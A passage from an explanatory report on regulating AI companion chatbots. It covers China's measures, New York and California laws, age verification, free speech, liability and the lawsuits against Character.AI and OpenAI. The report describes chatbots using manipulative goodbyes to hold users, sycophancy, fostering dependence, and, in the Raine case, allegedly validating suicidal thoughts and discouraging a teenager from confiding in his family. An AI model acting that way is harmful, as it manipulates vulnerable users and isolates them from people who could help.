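- Article 10 forbids companies to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
- Article 13 requires a company to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is clearly in danger.
- Article 18 requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use, and a separate prominent notice that the content is AI-generated if a user shows signs of overdependence.
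- Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without using further conversation to hold them back.

China gives minors extra protection. Companies may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to provide other emotional services to children under 14. C's romance would therefore be unlawful there, regardless of how the persona ended conversations.

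Article 8 comes closest to banning overreliance itself, but its wording is unclear in translation. In the Japanese translation, a company breaks the rule if it panders to users, causes dependence or addiction, and damages their relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), an English summary on a Chinese government website, joins these with "or", so any one of them might be enough. The difference would decide the case of B, the 35-year-old who stopped playing football and answering a brother's calls. If all three are required, a regulator would have to show that the app had damaged B's relationships, even though depression might have come first. If one is enough, an app could break the law by making B dependent on it, even if B still saw everyone as before.

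The scope is just as uncertain. Before the agencies finished the measures, Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that their impact would depend on whether they covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless they involve continuing emotional interaction, but people confide in work assistants too. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, by the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), argues that the core concepts still need better definitions. It also says the rules on vulnerable groups should consider mental condition, which would protect a 30-year-old with a history of psychosis as well as children and the elderly.

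Chen Liang, a law school dean quoted by Economic Information Daily, expects the measures to move companies away from maximising engagement. But the first visible effect was that Doubao and Qwen, which have roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users, removed custom personas while keeping their assistants. Some people lost personas they had modelled on a dead relative or partner, while some parents were relieved. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed its users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and smaller apps kept running. The measures may therefore have moved some attached users to other products instead of reducing their dependence.

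The fines are too small to explain why such large companies reacted so quickly. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. But the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, and app stores must check a service's safety filings before listing it.

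#### The same two messages in China

Neither message breaks a specific rule in China. A company may ask an adult how they are feeling and refer to last week's conversation. The measures let users delete their chat history and restrict its use for training models, but they don't stop the chatbot from remembering it. If C had said something last week that clearly showed a threat to life, the company would have had to contact C's guardian then.

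The messages could still matter as part of a pattern. An assistant that asks about its users' feelings every day begins to look like a service for continuing emotional interaction, which would bring it under the measures. If the company keeps the question because it brings people back, a regulator might also treat this as evidence that the company is trying to induce dependence.

| User | "How are you feeling today?", unprompted | "You told me last week you were struggling" |
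|---|---|---|
| Aged 15, New York | Unlawful under clause (e) | Unlawful under clause (f), and under (e) if unprompted |
| Aged 15, California, from July 2027 | No push notification without a parent's permission; probably lawful inside a chat | Needs a parent's permission, unless it is necessary for safety |
| Aged 15, China | Lawful, unless it comes from a virtual partner or relative | The same |
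| Confirmed adult, New York or California | Lawful | Lawful |
| Adult, China | Lawful, unless it is part of an effort to induce dependence | The same |

### Age checks and privacy

The New York law in that table also affects many adults. An operator may provide the twelve features only if the user is not a known minor and the operator has used an approved method to establish this. Providing them without this check breaks the law even if the user is an adult. A, the invented 61-year-old who lives alone, would have to pass an age check before a chatbot could ask, unprompted, whether A was feeling any better. According to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), operators can either remove the features for New York users or establish that those who want them are adults.

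The act accepts a user's own word about their age only if they say they are a minor, so an adult can't pass by ticking a box. Operators must offer more than one method of checking age, and at least one must either avoid government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. An operator could therefore rely on identity documents if an outside company checked them and passed on only the result. The operator must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires the operator to keep it. Gioino (2026) also reports the deletion requirement in *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action*.

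This is a serious attempt to protect privacy. James Steyer, the chief executive of Common Sense Media, defended the bill partly by saying its age checks would be "privacy-protective". Once an operator has deleted someone's age data, nobody can leak it or sell it later. But deletion doesn't help adults whom the check mistakes for minors. If software that estimates age from a face made that mistake with 5% of adults, 50,000 of every million would have to try another method or accept the children's version. Some people who confide in a chatbot because it feels anonymous might leave when asked for a photo.

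California relies mostly on phones and app stores to check age. Under an earlier state law, they send an app the user's age bracket, so the operator doesn't need to see a document or a face. This reveals less about the user, but if C borrows a parent's phone, the age bracket may be the parent's. SB 1119 also lets an operator skip the age check and give everyone the children's protections. Until such an operator actually knew that A was an adult, its chatbot would not remember A's earlier chats, and A could use it for only two hours a day.

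Just Security reports that children in China can still register with an adult's details, although the country's ability to use phone numbers and national identity numbers should make age checks much easier. Under Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the measures took effect, the app "may" require age verification. Its minor mode was strict, leaving only four personas (a homework helper and tutors in physics, English and classical Chinese), but such a mode protects few children if they can avoid it by not giving their age.

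### Free speech

New York's act restricts what a chatbot writes, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech because of its content. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because children also have a right to receive ideas. An operator could argue that a chatbot's opinion of a poem deserves at least as much protection as a violent game. Courts have not yet settled whether a model's output counts as anyone's speech.

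The state's best reply is that it is regulating how a product works, as it might regulate a toy. The act bars certain "design features", and it would apply no matter which political party or poem the chatbot praised. This reply is fairly convincing for features that stop a child from leaving and for false claims to be human, but less so for clause (c), which bars a chatbot from presenting any output to a minor as its own opinion.

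The age checks raise a related problem because adults would have to prove their age before a chatbot could ask how they feel. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required pornographic websites to verify age. That ruling helps New York defend clause (l), but it concerned sexual material that states may keep from children, and a court might be less willing to allow age checks here. If it rejected some clauses, the act would let it leave the rest in force.

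### The EU, Britain, Australia and Washington

The European Union's main rule on chatbots is closer to SB 243 than to New York's list. Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that, from 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to disclose that their products aren't human. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. The ban could cover a companion that pressures a user into a ruinous decision, but probably not one that keeps a user up a minute past bedtime.

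Britain's Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with each other. It therefore applies more clearly to apps where people publish characters for others to use than to private conversations between one user and a model. Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes in 2025 that require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children. These codes focus more on harmful content than on users' attachment to chatbots.

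The United States has no federal law on AI companionship comparable to these state acts. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess companion chatbots and protect children. Nearly a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. States have continued to regulate AI, although President Trump has warned them not to. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. For minors, these laws target specific tactics, such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, which makes them narrower than New York's act but easier to apply.

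### What adults are left with

American laws give B very little protection. In New York and California, B's app must disclose that it is artificial and must respond if B mentions suicide. But once the operator has confirmed that B is an adult, the companion may flatter B, claim to miss B and ask "You're leaving already?" at midnight. The laws allow this even though De Freitas and colleagues showed, in research with only adult participants, that manipulative replies delay people who are trying to leave.

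Just Security argues that American lawmakers should treat emotional dependence as a risk for every age group and regulate it through product design, ideally at the federal level. The case against this is that adults are entitled to choose relationships that others find unwise, and that the same use of a companion can be dependence for one person and comfort for another. An official would have no good evidence for deciding whether half an hour a night with a companion was excessive for a particular person. China's experience also suggests that companies may respond to a vague rule about dependence by deleting the companions.

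A narrower rule would avoid most of these difficulties. Article 19 of China's measures requires a service to stop when the user asks to leave, and regulators can enforce it without deciding how attached the user is. An inspector can say goodbye to an app 200 times and count the replies meant to keep the user from leaving, much as De Freitas and colleagues did. American legislators could adopt this rule for adults without an age check. It would make logging off easier for B, though it wouldn't make B call the brother back.

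## Who is responsible when a user is harmed

A rule about goodbyes might help B log off tonight, but we would still have to decide who is responsible for what happened over the past six months. The app's operator, the company that trained the model, B's doctor, B's brother and B all had some chance to change it. We can divide responsibility among them by asking who could have foreseen the harm, who could have prevented it, and who gained from B's use of the app.

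### Foresight, prevention and gain

Responsibility should depend mostly on who could have prevented the harm and how easily, because it makes no sense to blame people for something they couldn't have stopped. An engineer could remove "You're leaving already?" from a companion's replies in an afternoon, but a million users would each have to resist it every night. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. By that standard, the operator should bear the cost of harm from a clingy goodbye.

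An operator with a million users knows that some of them will become suicidal, even if it can't tell which ones. That degree of foresight is enough to require a crisis plan, but not enough to blame the operator for missing someone who gave no sign. Profiting from a user is the weakest evidence of responsibility for harm, since a bookshop also profits from people who stay up too late reading. But it is a good reason to make whoever profits pay for precautions.

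OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and operates ChatGPT, but a small companion app may rent its model from another developer. That developer is better placed to find faults in the model, such as sycophancy, because it can test the model before anyone uses it. The app's operator writes the persona, decides when to send notifications, and holds the records of B's growing use. If the operator instructed the companion to plead, the developer shares the blame only if it knew about this or could easily have blocked it. Plaintiffs have also sued companies less directly involved, such as Google and Microsoft. Their responsibility should depend on how much control they had over the product, and investment alone is a weak reason to hold them liable.

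App stores take a share of many subscriptions and can remove an app from sale, but they can't see conversations. They can reasonably help with age checks and false advertising, but can do little about chatbots that flatter users. Regulators can change every operator's behaviour at once, but only after they learn of a problem, so the fair criticism is usually that they acted too late.

A clinician may know a particular patient's risks better than anyone else, but needs to know that the patient is using a chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist didn't know about the suicidal thoughts she had confided to ChatGPT. Asking "Do you ever talk to a chatbot about this?" takes a few seconds, and it matters most for patients with a history of psychosis or mania.

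Parents know their child but often can't see the danger. In Brookings' *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), a panel discussion held in May, the law professor Gaia Bernstein said that parents tend to hear about a child's social media account because somebody sees the child there. Nobody else sees a private chat. She said some parents whose children died had watched them closely and still hadn't found out about the chats. It would be unfair to blame parents who never received an alert, but less so to blame those who received one and ignored it.

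Schools face a similar problem when they supply the chatbot. Erin Mote, who moderated the panel, noted that American teachers must report suspected abuse, and asked what happens if a pupil discloses abuse to the school's chatbot instead. The Winterset, Iowa, school district banned AI companions while it worked through such questions.

Users' responsibility should depend on what they could understand and control at the time. B can foresee being late for work better than any company can, and only B can answer the brother's calls. But B has twice tried and failed to cut down, so B has limited power to prevent the harm. The man who saw 417 on licence plates had even less once he was manic.

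### The case for holding companies responsible

The company can see patterns across millions of conversations that no single user can see. OpenAI's own estimates of suicidal planning among its users mean it can foresee that some of them will be in serious trouble, though it can't name them in advance. It can also compare two versions of a model and keep the safer one, which no parent or therapist can do.

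Competition strengthens the argument. Bernstein told the panel that a company that makes its companion less human-like and less flattering will lose users to its rivals, so even managers who are uneasy about the risks have a reason not to make those changes. If every company had to pay for the harm it caused, being careful would put a company at less of a disadvantage. Companies can also spread the cost of harm, which a bereaved family cannot do. An operator with 100 million users could raise $100 million by charging each of them a dollar a year, enough to pay $1 million to each of 100 families.

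Companies often warn users that a chatbot doesn't provide medical or psychological services. Sara Gerke, a health law professor on the panel, said that such disclaimers would make it hard to sue companies successfully, even though the companies know that people use chatbots for exactly those purposes. She mentioned a proposal in Illinois to stop companies from relying on disclaimers in this way. She also suggested giving companies a fiduciary duty, like a doctor's duty to put a patient's interests first, because users are vulnerable and companies know far more than they do. Such a duty would rule out profitable tactics that hurt users, even if no statute mentioned them. But a company would have to find out what a user's interests are, and it might do so by watching the user more closely.

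Making companies pay for every bad outcome is a problem because courts hear from people whom a chatbot harmed but rarely from people it helped. Kitchen, the man in Alberta who believes he would have taken his own life without a chatbot, has no reason to sue anyone. A company that fears lawsuits and gets no credit for helping people like him might program its chatbot to end the conversation whenever someone mentions death. Courts can reduce that danger by treating abrupt refusal as a design choice that can also be careless.

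### The case for adult autonomy

Adults may drink, climb mountains, read bleak philosophy and keep friends who are bad for them. An operator held responsible for how its adult users' friendships turned out would have to learn about those friendships, which would mean asking about B's brother and checking B's answers. It might also decide that A is too risky a customer because A lives alone, even though nobody has seen any sign of danger. A rule that lonely adults can't choose their own company also treats loneliness as a kind of incapacity.

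This argument is persuasive, but it holds only if the adult knows what the product is and can leave it. A companion that falsely claims to suffer, or role-plays grabbing a user's arm when they say goodbye, interferes with the choice the argument is meant to protect. Autonomy is also a poor guide in a suicidal crisis, because someone who wants to die tonight may be grateful next month that somebody intervened.

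It therefore makes sense to hold the company responsible for what its product does to adults, including false statements, pressure to stay and dangerous replies in a crisis. The adult remains responsible for ordinary decisions, such as spending an evening with a chatbot instead of at football. A child's choice should carry much less weight. The distinction matters in court because many of the people whose deaths led to lawsuits were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight early suits against OpenAI, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

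### Four legal routes

American plaintiffs have mostly used four kinds of claim, and a single lawsuit can combine them. The details vary by state.

| Route | What the plaintiff must prove | Main difficulty with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The chatbot is a product, and a defect in its design caused the injury | Companies argue that it is a service |
| Negligence | The company owed the person a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury | Whether the company owed that duty and could have foreseen the harm |
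| Consumer deception | The company misled consumers about something that mattered to them | General promises about safety are hard to prove false |
| Breach of a statutory duty | The company broke a law meant to prevent this kind of harm, and the breach caused it | Laws written for chatbots are newer than many of the injuries |

Product liability is attractive to families because they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. In California, a design can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits. In a memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs blame five features of ChatGPT: memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, insistence on continuing the conversation, and constant availability that can take the place of people. Researchers worry about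 much the same features, but the evidence of harm is stronger for some than for others. A jury could more easily find that sycophancy was a defect than that constant availability was.

A later model could help the plaintiffs show that a safer design was possible. GPT-5, for example, did much better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's test on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI could reply that nobody knew how to build GPT-5 when GPT-4o came out.

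A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn people of its risks. A family making this kind of claim has to persuade a jury that the user would have avoided the product if he or she had known of the risk. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), Habib says his son wouldn't have touched ChatGPT if he had known of a risk.

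OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. If the courts agree, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the company behaved unreasonably. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed as a rule of thumb that a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose that removing clingy goodbyes would cost an operator $200,000 a year in lost subscriptions and prevent one serious injury, costing $1 million, every two years. The expected saving is $500,000 a year, so keeping the goodbyes would be careless, though in practice nobody knows how many injuries they cause.

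Negligence also requires a duty to the person who was hurt. A woman has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That defence would be weaker if a user had explicitly told ChatGPT that they wanted to die.

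A consumer deception claim is about what the company told the public, so a state can often bring one without tracing a particular person's injury to a particular conversation. The state can seek penalties and changes to the product, but winning doesn't necessarily compensate an injured user's family.

Four of the eight early suits against OpenAI rely on breach of a statutory duty, which American lawyers call negligence per se. Adam Raine died in April 2025, before California's first AI companion law took effect, so a case like his has to rest on older laws. The plaintiffs' memorandum cites California's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and on deliberately encouraging suicide. They will have difficulty showing that the encouragement was deliberate, since OpenAI can argue that a model has no intentions and that its staff never wanted anyone to die. New laws should make these claims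 easier for people injured in future, because it is simpler to prove that a crisis protocol was missing than to prove intent.

### Why causation is hard to prove in a suicide

Three of the four routes require proof that the company's wrong caused the injury. Suicide usually has several causes, such as depression, a breakup, bullying or violence at home, and the person who could best explain it has died. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide because they treated it as an independent act that broke the chain of causation. They make exceptions, for instance when a hospital had custody of a suicidal patient or when the defendant's wrong brought on the person's mental state. Plaintiffs suing over a chatbot have to persuade the court that their case qualifies as an exception.

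Families who sue also have to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death, which can be impossible even when a product is killing people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of an operator's 10 million users would die by suicide in a year without its chatbot, and that 1,500 die with it. The chatbot has caused 500 extra deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 1,500 is only a third, so on these figures alone every family would lose. The chance would pass 50% only if the chatbot more than doubled the number of deaths. If the chatbot instead caused 500 deaths and prevented 500 others, the total wouldn't change, but 500 families would still have a genuine complaint.

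Lawyers therefore need evidence about the individual, and chat logs provide more of it than is available in most suicide cases. If someone was about to tell his mother how he felt and the chatbot talked him out of it, the log will show the order of events. It won't show what he never typed, or what his mother would have done. Because the plaintiffs' complaint is about the chatbot's design, the right comparison is usually with what would have happened with a safer version. In this example, a jury has to ask whether he would have lived if the chatbot had urged him to speak to his mother.

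Companies will look for other explanations for the harm. In the separate lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health, the two sides are arguing about whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence may be highly relevant to what caused the harm, but it can also force a family to defend itself in public after a child's death. A child from a violent home may also be the kind of user a company should have expected.

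The Habib family anticipates this defence. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations representing the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental health issues and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, it rules out some other explanations, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT was the cause, because teenagers can hide distress from everyone around them.

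California juries ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, so a chatbot doesn't have to be the only cause. In many states, a jury can also divide the blame. If the jury put a family's loss at $1 million and the company's share of the fault at 70%, the company would pay $700,000.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's parent company, its two founders and Google in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. According to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), she claimed product liability, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

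In May 2025, the judge let most of the claims go ahead despite the defendants' request to dismiss the case, and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling was an important but limited win for Garcia. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and said only that she was not prepared to hold at that point that its output was speech. Another court could decide differently, and she could have revisited the question herself.

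In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms they did not make public. A settlement can spare a family a trial and provide some compensation, but it leaves the facts undecided. No jury ruled on whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. Because Character.AI is bankrupt, anyone who sues it now will also have to compete with its other creditors.

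### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists their claims as defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and a violation of California's unfair competition law. Their lawyers at Edelson (2026) say that GPT-4o fostered psychological dependence in Adam, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Bernstein read a message from the case to the Brookings panel. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot replied that his brother knew only what Adam let him see, but that it had seen everything and was "still your friend". A court could judge that reply inappropriate whether or not it found that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

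In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. These are OpenAI's claims, just as it is the family's claim that ChatGPT cultivated his dependence. Even if ChatGPT did direct him to help that often, a jury would have to weigh those messages against the ones that discouraged him from seeking it.

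In February 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered California courts to handle the Raine case together with eleven others. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Coordination avoids repeating the same arguments in several courts, but it put all twelve cases on hold until the courts assigned a judge. In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December there were 33. The central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

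Some of the plaintiffs are suing over harm to themselves rather than the death of someone close to them. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works filed suits in October, which their lawyers expect to join the group. Both claim that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are recovering. They can testify about what happened to them, and doctors can examine them. But their lawyers will still have to show that heavy use came before the illness and wasn't an early symptom of it.

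In a related federal case, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a part in a man killing his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the overlap with the California cases did not justify dismissing or pausing this one. His decision concerned which courts should hear the claims, not whether they are true.

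### The ten states suing OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's own page about parental controls, which suggests that the state disputes OpenAI's claims about them.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and the public by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions, and they treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper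 consent. Because the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, they shouldn't count as eight independent investigations.

*AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November in Multnomah County, seeking $2.035 billion. The suit, brought under the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act, alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm that a parent has agreed to a teenager's use, and that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when young users asked about topics such as suicide and eating disorders. Common Sense Media's tests of new teen accounts support part of the claim about alerts, but no court has examined it yet. In OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield says that no specific incident in Oregon led to the suit. Unlike a family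 suing for wrongful death, a state alleging deception can sue without one.

OpenAI didn't immediately comment on Oregon's suit. It has called keeping communities safe a "top priority", and it responded to the earlier state suits by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Those features help its defence only if they work about as well as the company's statements would lead parents to expect. None of the ten state suits has yet produced a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

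### Companions as a public-health problem

Lawsuits depend on proving what happened to one person, which is difficult in the hypothetical case of 1,500 deaths. A public-health agency could act on the 500 extra deaths without knowing which 500 they were. Bernstein argued for this approach at the Brookings panel, drawing on her policy brief *From Bans to Recalls*. She divides the harm from companions into three layers: missing guardrails, which can allow replies that encourage suicide; addictive features; and the displacement of human relationships, especially for children who are still learning social skills. She thinks most laws and bills fail to address the third layer.

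In the long run, Bernstein wants regulators to approve companions before sale and monitor them afterwards, as they do with drugs. Since companions are already on the market, she considers recalls the most urgent tool. American agencies can order recalls of cars and medical devices but seldom need to, because companies prefer to fix a problem before the agency forces them to. A recalled product can return to the market once it is safe. Bernstein argues that a ban on companions for minors is really a recall, and that it would push companies to compete on safety instead of speed.

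A recall power would suit some of the problems well. An agency could withdraw a companion that encourages self-harm or pleads with users who say goodbye, then test the repaired version before allowing it back. A regulator worried about displacement would have more trouble deciding what repair to require, because nobody has established how much displacement companions cause or which feature causes it. Bernstein pointed out that loneliness has been compared to smoking 15 cigarettes a day, but that comparison doesn't show that companions make people lonely, and the trials so far have found little average effect on adults.

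The bills Bernstein supports also differ from a recall because they forbid chatbots from simulating a human relationship with a child. A carmaker can fix the brakes and sell the same car again, but a company couldn't fix C's romantic persona and offer it to children again, because the bills forbid the relationship itself. It would be more honest to defend this as a ban. Children's inexperience of relationships and the difficulty of supervising a private chat are reasonable grounds for one. When Mote asked each panellist to choose a single measure, all three chose age limits or a ban for minors. Bernstein opposed letting parents opt out, because children would pressure them into consenting. The panel included no opponents of a ban, so their agreement isn't evidence of a wider consensus.

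### Companions as medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has the power to regulate medical devices, so regulating AI companions as devices might not require a new law. Darrell West, a Brookings researcher on the panel, said the agency doesn't currently treat many companions as devices, but could decide that people use them that way and that some are causing harm.

Under American law, whether something is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do, such as treating a disease. This test works well for a therapeutic chatbot, because the FDA can require the maker to support its claims with evidence and report injuries. But it works badly for a companion sold as a friend. A's nightly chats don't treat any illness, so it is unclear what the company would have to prove. Companies could also avoid review by deleting the word "therapy" from their advertising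 without changing the chatbot, which would leave users less protected.

Public-health regulation could cover Replika and ChatGPT regardless of how their companies describe them. But it would probably need new legislation, and an agency with broad powers over "unhealthy" relationships might restrict harmless ones. Regulators could combine the two approaches by treating products that claim to cure or relieve an illness as medical devices, monitoring all widely used chatbots for serious injuries, and reserving recalls for faults that an inspector can test for.

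Neither approach automatically protects what people confide. West noted that HIPAA, the federal privacy law that covers conversations with a doctor, doesn't cover the same conversation with an AI companion, and proposed similar protection for it.

### What each party owes

The table separates duties that at least one jurisdiction already imposes from those that remain proposals. A developer that runs its own chatbot has the operator's duties too.

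| Party | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test for sycophancy and for failures in long conversations before release | Proposal |
| Developers and operators | Not mislead the public about safety | Law across the United States |
| Operators | Disclose that the chatbot is artificial, and respond to suicidal users | Law in New York and California |
| Operators | Assess and reduce risks to children | Law in California, from July 2027 |
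| Operators | Let users leave without pressure | Law in China; proposal for American adults |
| Operators | Put users' interests first, as a fiduciary | Proposal |
| App stores | Pass on a user's age bracket | Law in California |
| App stores | Check an app's safety filings before listing it | Law in China |
| Regulators | Monitor injuries and recall companions with testable faults | Proposal |
| Regulators | Require proof from chatbots that claim to treat illness | The FDA has power over medical devices; wider use of it is a proposal |
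| Clinicians | Take reasonable care of patients | Law |
| Clinicians | Ask patients whether they confide in a chatbot | Proposal |
| Schools | Report suspected abuse | Law for American teachers; unclear for disclosures to a school's chatbot |
| Parents | Talk to children about chatbots, link accounts and act on alerts | Proposal |
| Adult users | Set their own limits and choose a trusted contact | Voluntary |
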